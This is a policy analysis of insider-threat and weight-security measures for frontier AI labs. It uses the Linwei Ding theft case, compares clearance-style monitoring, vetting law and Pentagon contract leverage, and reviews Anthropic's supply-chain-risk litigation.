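Defense, aerospace and chip companies already employ foreign staff while handling technology they can't freely export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person in an American office legally counts as an export to that person's country. These companies use technology control plans, which set out who can see what and under which conditions. In these plans, the Commerce Department looks for management support, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

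Just Security recommends the same kind of plan for frontier labs, with one change. An aerospace company can log who opened a controlled drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file, so a lab would need to log prompts and the model's answers. These logs could help catch an employee collecting weapons information, but they would do little about one who copied the weights and queried them at home.

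Arms export rules include a test that judges people by their conduct. One exemption lets a company share certain defense technology after screening employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, business ties, and other behavior that suggests the person might pass technology on. The exemption is mainly for foreign companies that receive American technology, so a US lab would borrow the test rather than rely on the exemption.

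This test would give little weight to visits by Maya's husband to his parents in Mumbai, because India isn't a listed country. A colleague who often visited Beijing would face more questions, but could explain the trips. The test is fairer than an outright bar, though it still makes life harder for people whose families live in listed countries. It also depends on employees reporting their contacts honestly.

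Some foreign staff would still need export licenses. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, and the government can make approval depend on the lab's control plan. The lab has to keep the employee away from the controlled work until the license arrives. Citizens of partner countries can see some technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. Maya's husband has a green card, so he wouldn't normally count as a foreign person under the export rules, although the June letter's reference to any "foreign national" might have included him.

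Arms technology is an even harder case because the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens, and a lab can't always predict whether a model's next answer will fall under the arms rules. Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of tests designed to produce weapons information while letting them use the models for other work. This would restrict their careers, especially if they specialize in safety testing, but it would affect far fewer people than the June order did.

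### What employment law allows

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a company shouldn't hand a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate it concerns.

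Disclosure rules could let a spy learn from a report exactly what investigators had noticed, but they also let an innocent applicant find out that the investigator confused them with somebody else. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the state's other protections in place.

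Thiergart and colleagues say their standard leaves open how to monitor staff under California's privacy law and Illinois's law on biometric data, and how to screen people in foreign offices. California also bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application, though they can ask later.

Federal discrimination law gives labs another reason to avoid creating their own nationality rules. Employers generally can't treat workers worse because of their national origin, or prefer citizens over certain other workers, including refugees and many green card holders. Both prohibitions have exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes. A lab that refused Maya's husband access to weights because he was Indian would have a much weaker legal defense than one following a federal order. The substantive-contacts test carries less risk because it concerns what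 people do, but a lab that applied it only to staff with Chinese names could still face a discrimination claim.

The main legal changes each proposal would need are as follows:

| Proposal | What it needs from the law |
|---|---|
| Graded vetting by the employer | Nothing to begin with; an act of Congress to override state disclosure rules |
| Pass-or-fail name screening | Authority for an agency to search its databases for labs and share the results |
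| Tailored investigation | New authority and procedures for DCSA |
| Clearances for access to weights | A change to the rule that only people who need classified information can have a clearance; a further change to include foreign citizens |
| Government-run project | Money and authority from Congress, and possibly a new category of restricted information |

A nationality bar would require less new legislation than most of these proposals, since the Commerce Department issued the June order under its existing export powers. In July the House Rules Committee proposed allowing a vote on a narrower bar, a defense bill amendment that would keep certain foreign nationals from countries of concern out of the nonpublic areas of national laboratories. The amendment would exempt green card holders and authorized laboratory staff, whom a ban on all foreign nationals would cover.

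### Political pressure and the right to appeal

Once the government decides who can work on a company's best model, it gains power over the company. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had sued after the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. The June order came from a different department, which gave a different reason. But the Pentagon dispute makes it easy to imagine officials delaying checks on staff at a lab they wanted to punish, or refusing to clear a researcher who had criticized the government.

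RUSI asks who sets the tiers for access to frontier models, under what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. Its questions are about outside users, but a lab employee could ask the same ones. Contractors' staff can get a statement of reasons and a hearing when the Pentagon refuses them a clearance, while a lab employee who failed a name search might get neither. If the government sent the lab a secret recommendation, the employee might never learn why they had lost access.

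Congress could reduce the risk by requiring published criteria, a deadline for each decision, and an appeal to someone outside the agency that made it. A reviewer with a clearance could examine secret evidence on the employee's behalf. Leaving the final decision with the lab would help too, but perhaps not much. Few companies would let someone handle their most valuable weights after the government had advised against it, especially if they hoped to win a Pentagon contract.

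## Would clearance-style monitoring have stopped known AI thefts?

Most proposals to vet lab staff assume that government-style monitoring catches thieves. The best test so far is the case of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied more than 1,000 confidential files while working at Google. The trial evidence shows what Google's security team saw and when. Ding was a Chinese citizen with a green card, so he could not have held an ordinary clearance, and the monitoring rules for cleared staff would not have covered him. The remaining question is what would have happened if Google had voluntarily used the same measures on him.

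### What an insider threat program must contain

Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, every cleared company must run a program to "gather, integrate, and report" signs of an insider threat. DCSA's *Insider Threat* explains that the requirement followed the Washington Navy Yard shooting of 2013, in which a cleared contractor killed 12 people. It took effect in 2016. The program has four main parts:

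- A senior official runs it. A group of companies can share one official, but each cleared company must appoint that person separately.
- All cleared employees get training before they first see classified information and every year afterward. They learn how foreign agents recruit insiders, what the warning signs are and how to report them.
- Departments share information. Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter* (2016) lists human resources, security, information assurance and legal staff as examples.
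- The company monitors what users do on classified systems and limits who can read the logs.

Information sharing is the least obvious of the four but may be the most useful, because it can connect facts that mean little alone. For example, human resources might know that an engineer is about to resign, while the security team knows that the same engineer has started copying files at night.

The company must also inspect its own program at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify to the government that it has done so. But the company only has to monitor classified systems and train cleared staff, so a lab could pass the inspection without looking at its commercial training cluster.

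Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a cleared company must tell the FBI about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations, and that wording is not limited to classified information. A cleared lab that suspected a foreign government of stealing its commercial weights would probably have to report it. But the lab would not have to look for such thefts, and an employee who took files to an American competitor would not normally be committing espionage.

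### How the files left Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centers that train large AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued until May 2, 2023. He copied material from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. According to the trial account in The Wire China, he uploaded 129 files on the first day.

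The files described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They did not include model weights. Prosecutors took a while to establish how many files had been taken. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500, and the 2025 version doubled it.

Meanwhile, in June 2022, a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, which he accepted without telling Google. He left Rongshu the next spring, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and pitched it to investors on stage in Beijing in November 2023. In one of his slides, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

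The table lists the main events alongside the measures a cleared company might use. The judgments about what would have worked are estimates made in hindsight.

| When | What happened | What would probably have raised an alarm | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 1,000 files | File-transfer monitoring that looks at volume and destination | Monitoring that looks for document labels |
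| June 2022 | Rongshu offers him a job | An honest report of outside work | Continuous vetting of American records |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He spends nearly five months in China | Foreign travel reports, or a check on where he logged in | File-transfer monitoring |
| November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan in Beijing | A search of Chinese public sources | Continuous vetting, or outside-work reports he had every reason not to file |
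| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files from China | File-transfer monitoring, which did raise an alarm | Continuous vetting |
| December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | A colleague scans his badge in California | A comparison of badge and login records | Badge records alone |

### The alarms that failed and the one that worked

Google already had versions of most of these measures, and Ding got past all of them for a year and a half. The company logged file transfers, told staff to report remote work abroad and automatically limited network access for employees traveling to China. Another system was supposed to alert security if someone's badge and login appeared in different places.

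His copying method explains part of this. A member of Google's security team testified that it removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as the author's name and the original folder. The team also had six million events a day to look through from the software that tracked uploads and downloads.

A rule that flagged large transfers would not have needed the labels. Few engineers have a good reason to send 129 PDFs to a personal account in one day, although Google's staff may move files between accounts more than most because the company sells online storage. Blocking all transfers to personal accounts would have been simpler, but Ding could still have photographed his screen.

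The travel rules might have drawn attention to Ding sooner. A cleared employee needs approval before a private trip abroad, and five months in China would have led to questions. Ding could have invented a family reason, but hiding the trip itself would have been harder, especially since continuous vetting can include checks on foreign travel.

Badge records were misleading because Ding had asked his intern to scan his badge so that he would seem to be in the office. The intern told the court that employees often did this for one another after Google began requiring them to come in. Badge data is of little use if a company tolerates this. Google also failed to notice that Ding's laptop was connecting from China.

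The alarm that worked came in early December 2023, when Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees. Google suspected that he wanted to recruit colleagues for a new venture. An investigator called him by video on December 8, the same day the intern scanned Ding's badge. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, and Ding appeared disheveled in a dark room. He said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case.

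Google failed to combine information it already had. Its logs contained the earlier uploads, and its investigators found them quickly once they searched. The sharing procedures in an insider threat program are meant for this situation. But the rules don't say how many months of logs an investigator should check before accepting an employee's explanation, so a cleared company could have made the same mistake.

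Google eventually learned of the Beijing pitch from someone outside the company and suspended Ding's access on or about December 29. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. The FBI searched his home on January 6, more than 19 months after the first upload.

Continuous vetting would probably have added little beyond the travel check, because its record checks don't reach China, where Ding did most of his other work. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's insider threat work was "horrific". That seems fair about Google's actions on December 8, but less fair about the earlier period, when the security team had no particular reason to single Ding out.

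### The verdict and the sentence

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for three hours. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

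The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that he meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone.

Some proposals would screen lab staff against intelligence databases for ties to foreign intelligence. That search would probably have cleared Ding, who was apparently working for himself and for private companies.

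On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. He has appealed. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

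According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained agent would presumably have avoided the public pitch, without which Google might not have received its tip.

### Two later cases

In a complaint filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that engineer Xuechen Li had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system around the time he sold about $7 million in shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI later sued OpenAI as well. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on June 15, 2026, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

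Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The judge did not decide whether Li took the files, so that remains an allegation.

If xAI's account is right, file-transfer monitoring was the only measure with a good chance of catching the copying. Li was moving between two American companies, so travel and foreign contact reports would have been irrelevant. A cleared employee might have had to report the share sale, but at a lab where many people sell shares, the sale would hardly stand out. The job offer would have been a more useful signal, because a lab can review a departing engineer's recent transfers without deciding that the person is suspicious. Google could have done the same when Ding resigned.

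The other case involved hacking tools, not AI, but it happened at the kind of company that defense security rules were written for. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight "zero-day exploits" (ways to break into software through flaws that nobody has fixed) from an American defense contractor between 2022 and 2025. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets, so the theft is not in dispute.

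Like a lab's training methods, an exploit can be a small file worth millions of dollars, so a limit on how fast data leaves the building would not have slowed Williams. Ordinary checks on bank accounts might have missed his payments, which came in cryptocurrency. He was also a senior manager, and a monitoring program must be able to investigate people who outrank the investigators.

### Cleared people who leaked anyway

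Edward Snowden, Jack Teixeira and Asif Rahman all held Top Secret clearances when they took classified documents.

Snowden worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. He had passed a reinvestigation in 2011, two years before he copied a huge number of files and gave some to journalists. He told his supervisor that he needed time off for medical treatment, then flew to Hong Kong. The agency had not yet installed its newest leak-detection software at the Hawaii site, so the theft was partly the agency's failure to use a tool it already owned.

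Teixeira's case is closer to Ding's because people had noticed his behavior. He was a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. In the fall of 2022, his supervisors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop looking at material he didn't need. They saw him doing it again in January 2023. The FBI arrested him that April, after the documents had spread across the internet, and he was later sentenced to 15 years. An Air Force investigation found that members of his unit had failed to report what they knew, even though the rules required them to.

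Rahman was a CIA analyst who had held his clearance since 2016. In October 2024 he printed and photographed two documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, which appeared online the next day. Investigators identified him within weeks, helped by the agency's own records, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months. The investigation was quick by the standards of insider cases, but it came too late to keep the documents secret. A lab might have more time to stop a theft of model weights, because the files are large, but it would have no more time than the CIA did if someone took a two-page description of a training method.

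These cases don't show that clearances are useless. Only a tiny number of the millions of people the government vets are known to have leaked on this scale. Some would-be thieves presumably never apply, fail the investigation or decide that the risk is too great, but nobody can count them. The law also punishes leaks of classified information more heavily than most thefts of company secrets, but clearing the people who handle a lab's commercial weights doesn't give the weights that protection.

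### Why most alarms would be false

Thieves are rare, so even a good monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and its system flags 80 percent of the thieves and 5 percent of everyone else. It will catch four thieves, miss one, and wrongly flag about 250 other employees. A flagged employee then has a 4 in 254 chance of being a thief, or about 1.6 percent.

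The result depends much more on false alarms than on the detection rate. Catching all five thieves would raise the figure only to about 2 percent.

| Version of the example | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Only one thief on the staff | 0.8 on average | 250 | 0.3% |
| False alarms cut to 0.5% | 4 | 25 | 14% |
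| A second, independent check with the original error rates | 3.2 on average | 12 or 13 | 20% |

The second check helps a lot, but it also clears some of the thieves. It has to use different evidence from the first. If the first check flags trips to China and the second flags calls to China, the same innocent people will fail both.

A false alarm rate of 5 percent a year is plausible. At its late 2025 rate, the government's continuous vetting would produce about 4.5 new alerts per 100 people over a year, and hardly any of them are likely to involve spies. If a system instead wrongly flagged a random 5 percent of staff every month, it would flag about 46 percent of them at least once in a year, or roughly 2,300 innocent people at this lab.

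Monitoring individual events is even harder. Google has six million uploads and downloads a day, so if one in 100,000 set off a false alarm, investigators would have 60 false alarms to check each day.

How a lab responds to a flag therefore matters more than the flag itself. Suspending 254 people to stop four thieves would wreck the research and probably drive good engineers away. One analyst could instead spend an hour reading each person's transfer logs and finish in about six weeks. That review would very likely have exposed Ding in December 2023, when Google spoke to him on a video call and already had records of more than 1,000 suspicious uploads.

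Any system that counts foreign travel and relatives abroad would also flag immigrants far more often than other staff. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022, shows what this can lead to. According to The Wire China, it brought a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

A lab can reduce the number of false alarms by watching fewer people. If only 150 employees had access to the full weights, the same 5 percent error rate would mean wrongly flagging seven or eight of them. Restricting access works for files but not for methods that hundreds of researchers need to know.

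### What people carry in their heads

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. If so, file monitoring misses some of a lab's most valuable secrets, because researchers can remember them and use them at a new employer.

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding about Google's internal document library and whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was after they left the job. He was too optimistic about the law, because a memorized trade secret can still be a trade secret. But a company would have great trouble proving that a former employee had used a secret they had memorized.

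A complicated system of chips and software is hard to rebuild from memory, though, so file monitoring still protects a good deal of what a lab knows. Ding had worked on Google's systems for years and still copied more than 14,000 pages. His lawyers said the notes were to help him retain what he had learned. When he and Rongshu's chairman sought funding in 2023, one investment firm turned them down partly because it wanted the implementation explained in more depth. Monitoring gives much less protection to a simple idea that a competent team could turn into code within a week.

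Contact reporting is the clearance measure that comes closest to dealing with theft by conversation. A cleared company must report attempts to extract information from its cleared employees, and a lab could ask everyone who knows its best methods to report such attempts. Ding would not have reported the man who was about to become his boss. But a recruiter had been introducing Ding to Chinese companies since 2021, and recruiters rarely approach only one engineer. If a colleague had reported a similar approach, Google could at least have learned what outsiders were asking about and warned the people who knew the answers.

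## Can contract terms replace a law on frontier AI security?

A lab may adopt most of the monitoring that could have caught Linwei Ding sooner, and it may also decide not to bother. Congress could pass a law that makes every frontier lab improve its security. The Pentagon could instead demand better security as a customer, in the agreements it signs with labs. This is sometimes called procurement as regulation, and for it to replace a law, five things would have to be true:

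- The labs that matter want defense work.
- The Pentagon may set terms that reach beyond what it buys.
- Losing the work would hurt a lab enough to change its behavior.
- The Pentagon will write strict terms and keep them.
- Somebody can check that labs comply.

Stricter contract terms give a lab more reason to turn down the work, and a lab that turns it down isn't bound by them. A law would apply whether or not the lab took the contract.

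### Which labs want the work

Most leading American labs currently want defense work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI took Pentagon awards in 2025, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Anthropic has since gone to court partly to keep its right to compete for such work.

But spies can pick the worst-protected lab, so labs without defense contracts matter. A startup with patient investors could train a very capable model before it had anything to sell, and no contract rule would apply to it. A lab can also want these contracts and be refused them, as Anthropic's case shows.

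### How far a customer's terms can reach

The Pentagon can decline to buy from a lab with poor security. But if it buys only Heron from Maya's lab, it may not be able to insist on protection for Kestrel, the lab's unreleased model.

The best precedent for broad contract terms is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1979. President Carter had asked companies to follow voluntary limits on wages and prices, then ordered agencies to withhold large contracts from companies that didn't. The limits applied to a contractor's wages and prices generally, including those in its commercial business. Unions objected that Carter was regulating wages without a statute. The court upheld the order under a 1949 law on government purchasing. It reasoned that restraint by contractors would probably save the government money, which tied the order closely enough to economy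 and efficiency. It also warned that the law did not let presidents use purchasing for any purpose they chose.

Courts mostly ruled the other way in the COVID-19 vaccine cases. In 2021 President Biden relied on the same 1949 law to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits concluded that he had probably exceeded his authority. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the law is about making the government's purchasing efficient, and doesn't let a president order whatever might make contractors themselves more efficient. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but it withdrew its ruling after Biden ended the mandate, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

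A presidential order to secure every frontier model a contractor owns would fall between these cases. Protecting the cluster that trains Heron is clearly linked to the Pentagon's purchase, since anyone who tampers with the training can damage the delivered model. The theft of Kestrel would harm the country without making Heron any worse or more expensive. The Pentagon could reply that both models share a cluster and training code, so an intruder who reaches one can probably reach the other. That argument would be much weaker if the lab kept Kestrel on a separate system.

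Congress can remove most of this doubt. Under Section 889, the ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, agencies may not contract with a company that uses the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Section 1513 similarly gives the Pentagon express authority over components of the AI it acquires, though probably not over Kestrel. The broadest contract terms would therefore be safest with a new statute behind them, but the main attraction of this approach is that it avoids the need for one.

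The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government can decide what its money pays for but can't use it to control what recipients say outside the program. A duty to secure model weights mostly doesn't regulate speech, so it would be less vulnerable to such a challenge than a term that stopped a lab from publishing research it had funded itself.

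None of these cases prevents a lab from accepting broad terms in a negotiated agreement, but the lab would need a good reason to do so.

### What a lab stands to lose

Pentagon money alone gives the labs little reason to accept security terms. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Their 2025 Pentagon awards were worth up to $200 million each over two years, or at most $200 million a year combined, which is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

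If either lab considered only this money, it would refuse any security term that cost more than $100 million a year, and probably many cheaper ones, because it also has to pay for the contracted work. Later contracts may be worth much more, but they would have to be enormous to pay for a data center built to SL5.

The Pentagon has far more leverage over a lab through the lab's other customers than through its own contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's estimate that a full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon award. Anthropic produced the estimate for a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it.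 More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

The Pentagon can apply this kind of pressure only if it can tell other companies to stop using a lab's products. Anthropic and the government have spent most of 2026 in court over whether the Pentagon can do this.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had been doing well by the Pentagon's own security standards. Judge Rita Lin's order states that DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which confirms what its job adverts implied. In June 2025, federal officials approved Claude for FedRAMP High and for IL4 and IL5 work. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

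In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic believed that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

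Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Hegseth based it on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
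|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on the Pentagon's sensitive computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic on almost every claim | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, it doesn't meet the definition | Yes, and the Pentagon doesn't need to show bad intent |
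| Was it punished for its speech? | Yes | No |

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. In the memo behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during combat. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that there was a risk the company might hide changes in a future version. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court majority in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. It found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model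 unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic argued that it had been open about its limits, that they had applied for two years without complaint, and that it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She cited, among other reasons, an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The majority in the Washington case reached the opposite conclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that it attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law doesn't cover a contractor's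 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

Neither court doubted that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and the risk of depending on a vendor with its own red lines is a good reason to do so. It is a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its commercial business, as Hegseth's announcement did. Judge Lin called that restriction a "secondary boycott" and found no authority for it. She also said the government has more freedom to end or refuse a contract than to control a company's dealings with everyone else, a distinction that matters for any contract rule.

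On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

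In late September, Judge Lin's ruling still blocked the broader ban, but under the Washington ruling the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. MeriTalk reported in April that the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Some contractors may drop the company's products entirely, since lawyers at Blank Rome have told them to assess whether to do so (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

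### What the dispute means for security terms

The Pentagon used its leverage to expand what it could do with Claude, not to make Anthropic guard its weights better. According to an undisputed account in Judge Lin's order, Hegseth said nothing at the February 24 meeting about Anthropic's models being insecure or open to compromise.

The prospect of losing billions didn't change Anthropic's mind. That may be weak evidence of how labs would respond to security demands, because few people regard server security as a matter of conscience. A lab that won't help build autonomous weapons might still accept an outside review of its training cluster, especially if its competitors had to accept one too.

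Ending a lab's government contracts also frees it from the security terms in them. It isn't clear how far this has happened to Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after the designation, but the government told Judge Lin that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. If the contracts end, most of their security duties will end too, and the Pentagon will have no contract with the company to which it can add Section 1513 terms. DCSA could also withdraw a facility clearance that the company no longer needed. NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies has the same side effect.

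The lab's models remain at least as valuable to a thief in the meantime. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, its own National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

The Washington ruling might still help officials who want to use leverage for security. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority held the designation could rest on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If so, the Pentagon could try to exclude a lab whose training cluster was easy to tamper with, even if everyone there meant well. Tampering fits the usual meaning of "supply chain risk" much better than usage terms do. Theft would be harder to include, because the Pentagon's copy of a model still works after someone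 steals another. Exclusion would also be a very heavy penalty for missing a security standard. CCIA warns that contractors already can't tell what else might count as a risk.

### Whether the Pentagon would be strict

The Pentagon can write a standard AI contract term quickly when it wants to. On January 9, 2026, three weeks after Congress enacted Section 1513, which ordered security requirements, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The security requirements still didn't exist in July.

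Hegseth's order was part of the "speed wins" strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote another line from it: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That line is about how models behave, but an official who believed it would probably also hesitate to delay a model over a security review. The Pentagon has already suspended much of CMMC because of its cost to contractors.

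The Pentagon also has mixed motives as a customer, because it wants a lab's newest model as soon as possible and would hurt itself by dropping the lab for poor security. When it labeled Anthropic a threat to national security, it gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. A lab that had only missed a security deadline could expect at least as much patience. A regulator can also be lenient, but it wouldn't lose software it relies on by enforcing the rules.

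The Pentagon's arguments in court give it a reason to be tougher on suppliers. Its lawyers said its main worry was that a supplier could secretly change a model before delivery. A foreign agent inside any lab could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other AI models. If officials believe this argument, they should want every supplier to show that nobody has tampered with its training, but their most visible response so far has been to exclude one supplier.

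### Whether anyone could check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including its information security and the models it uses internally, and not just a single system. At Maya's lab, auditors would examine the systems that hold Kestrel as well as the copy of Heron that the Pentagon bought.

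A contract can give inspectors access to systems that no regulation covers, without a new law, if the lab agrees to it. Finding good inspectors would be harder. The Pentagon currently relies mainly on self-assessments, and fraud settlements show how wrong those can be.

The Anthropic case also raises doubts about the Pentagon's technical judgment. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how Claude works, which the company could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. But that assessment was one memo, written hurriedly during a dispute, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers do test each new version of Claude before they install it. Testing a model's answers, however, takes different skills from working out whether a spy could copy its weights.

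Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the main AI systems it uses, but the deadline isn't until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the review excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research and testing. The excluded systems could include some of the most powerful models.

### What laws would do instead

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large AI developers whether or not they sell anything to the government, so it can cover Kestrel. It requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

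But each company chooses its own measures, so a lab could publish a weak standard and meet it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about that much every five minutes. A lab has to report a theft of weights to California only if the theft leads to death or injury, and nobody is likely to know that in the first few weeks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

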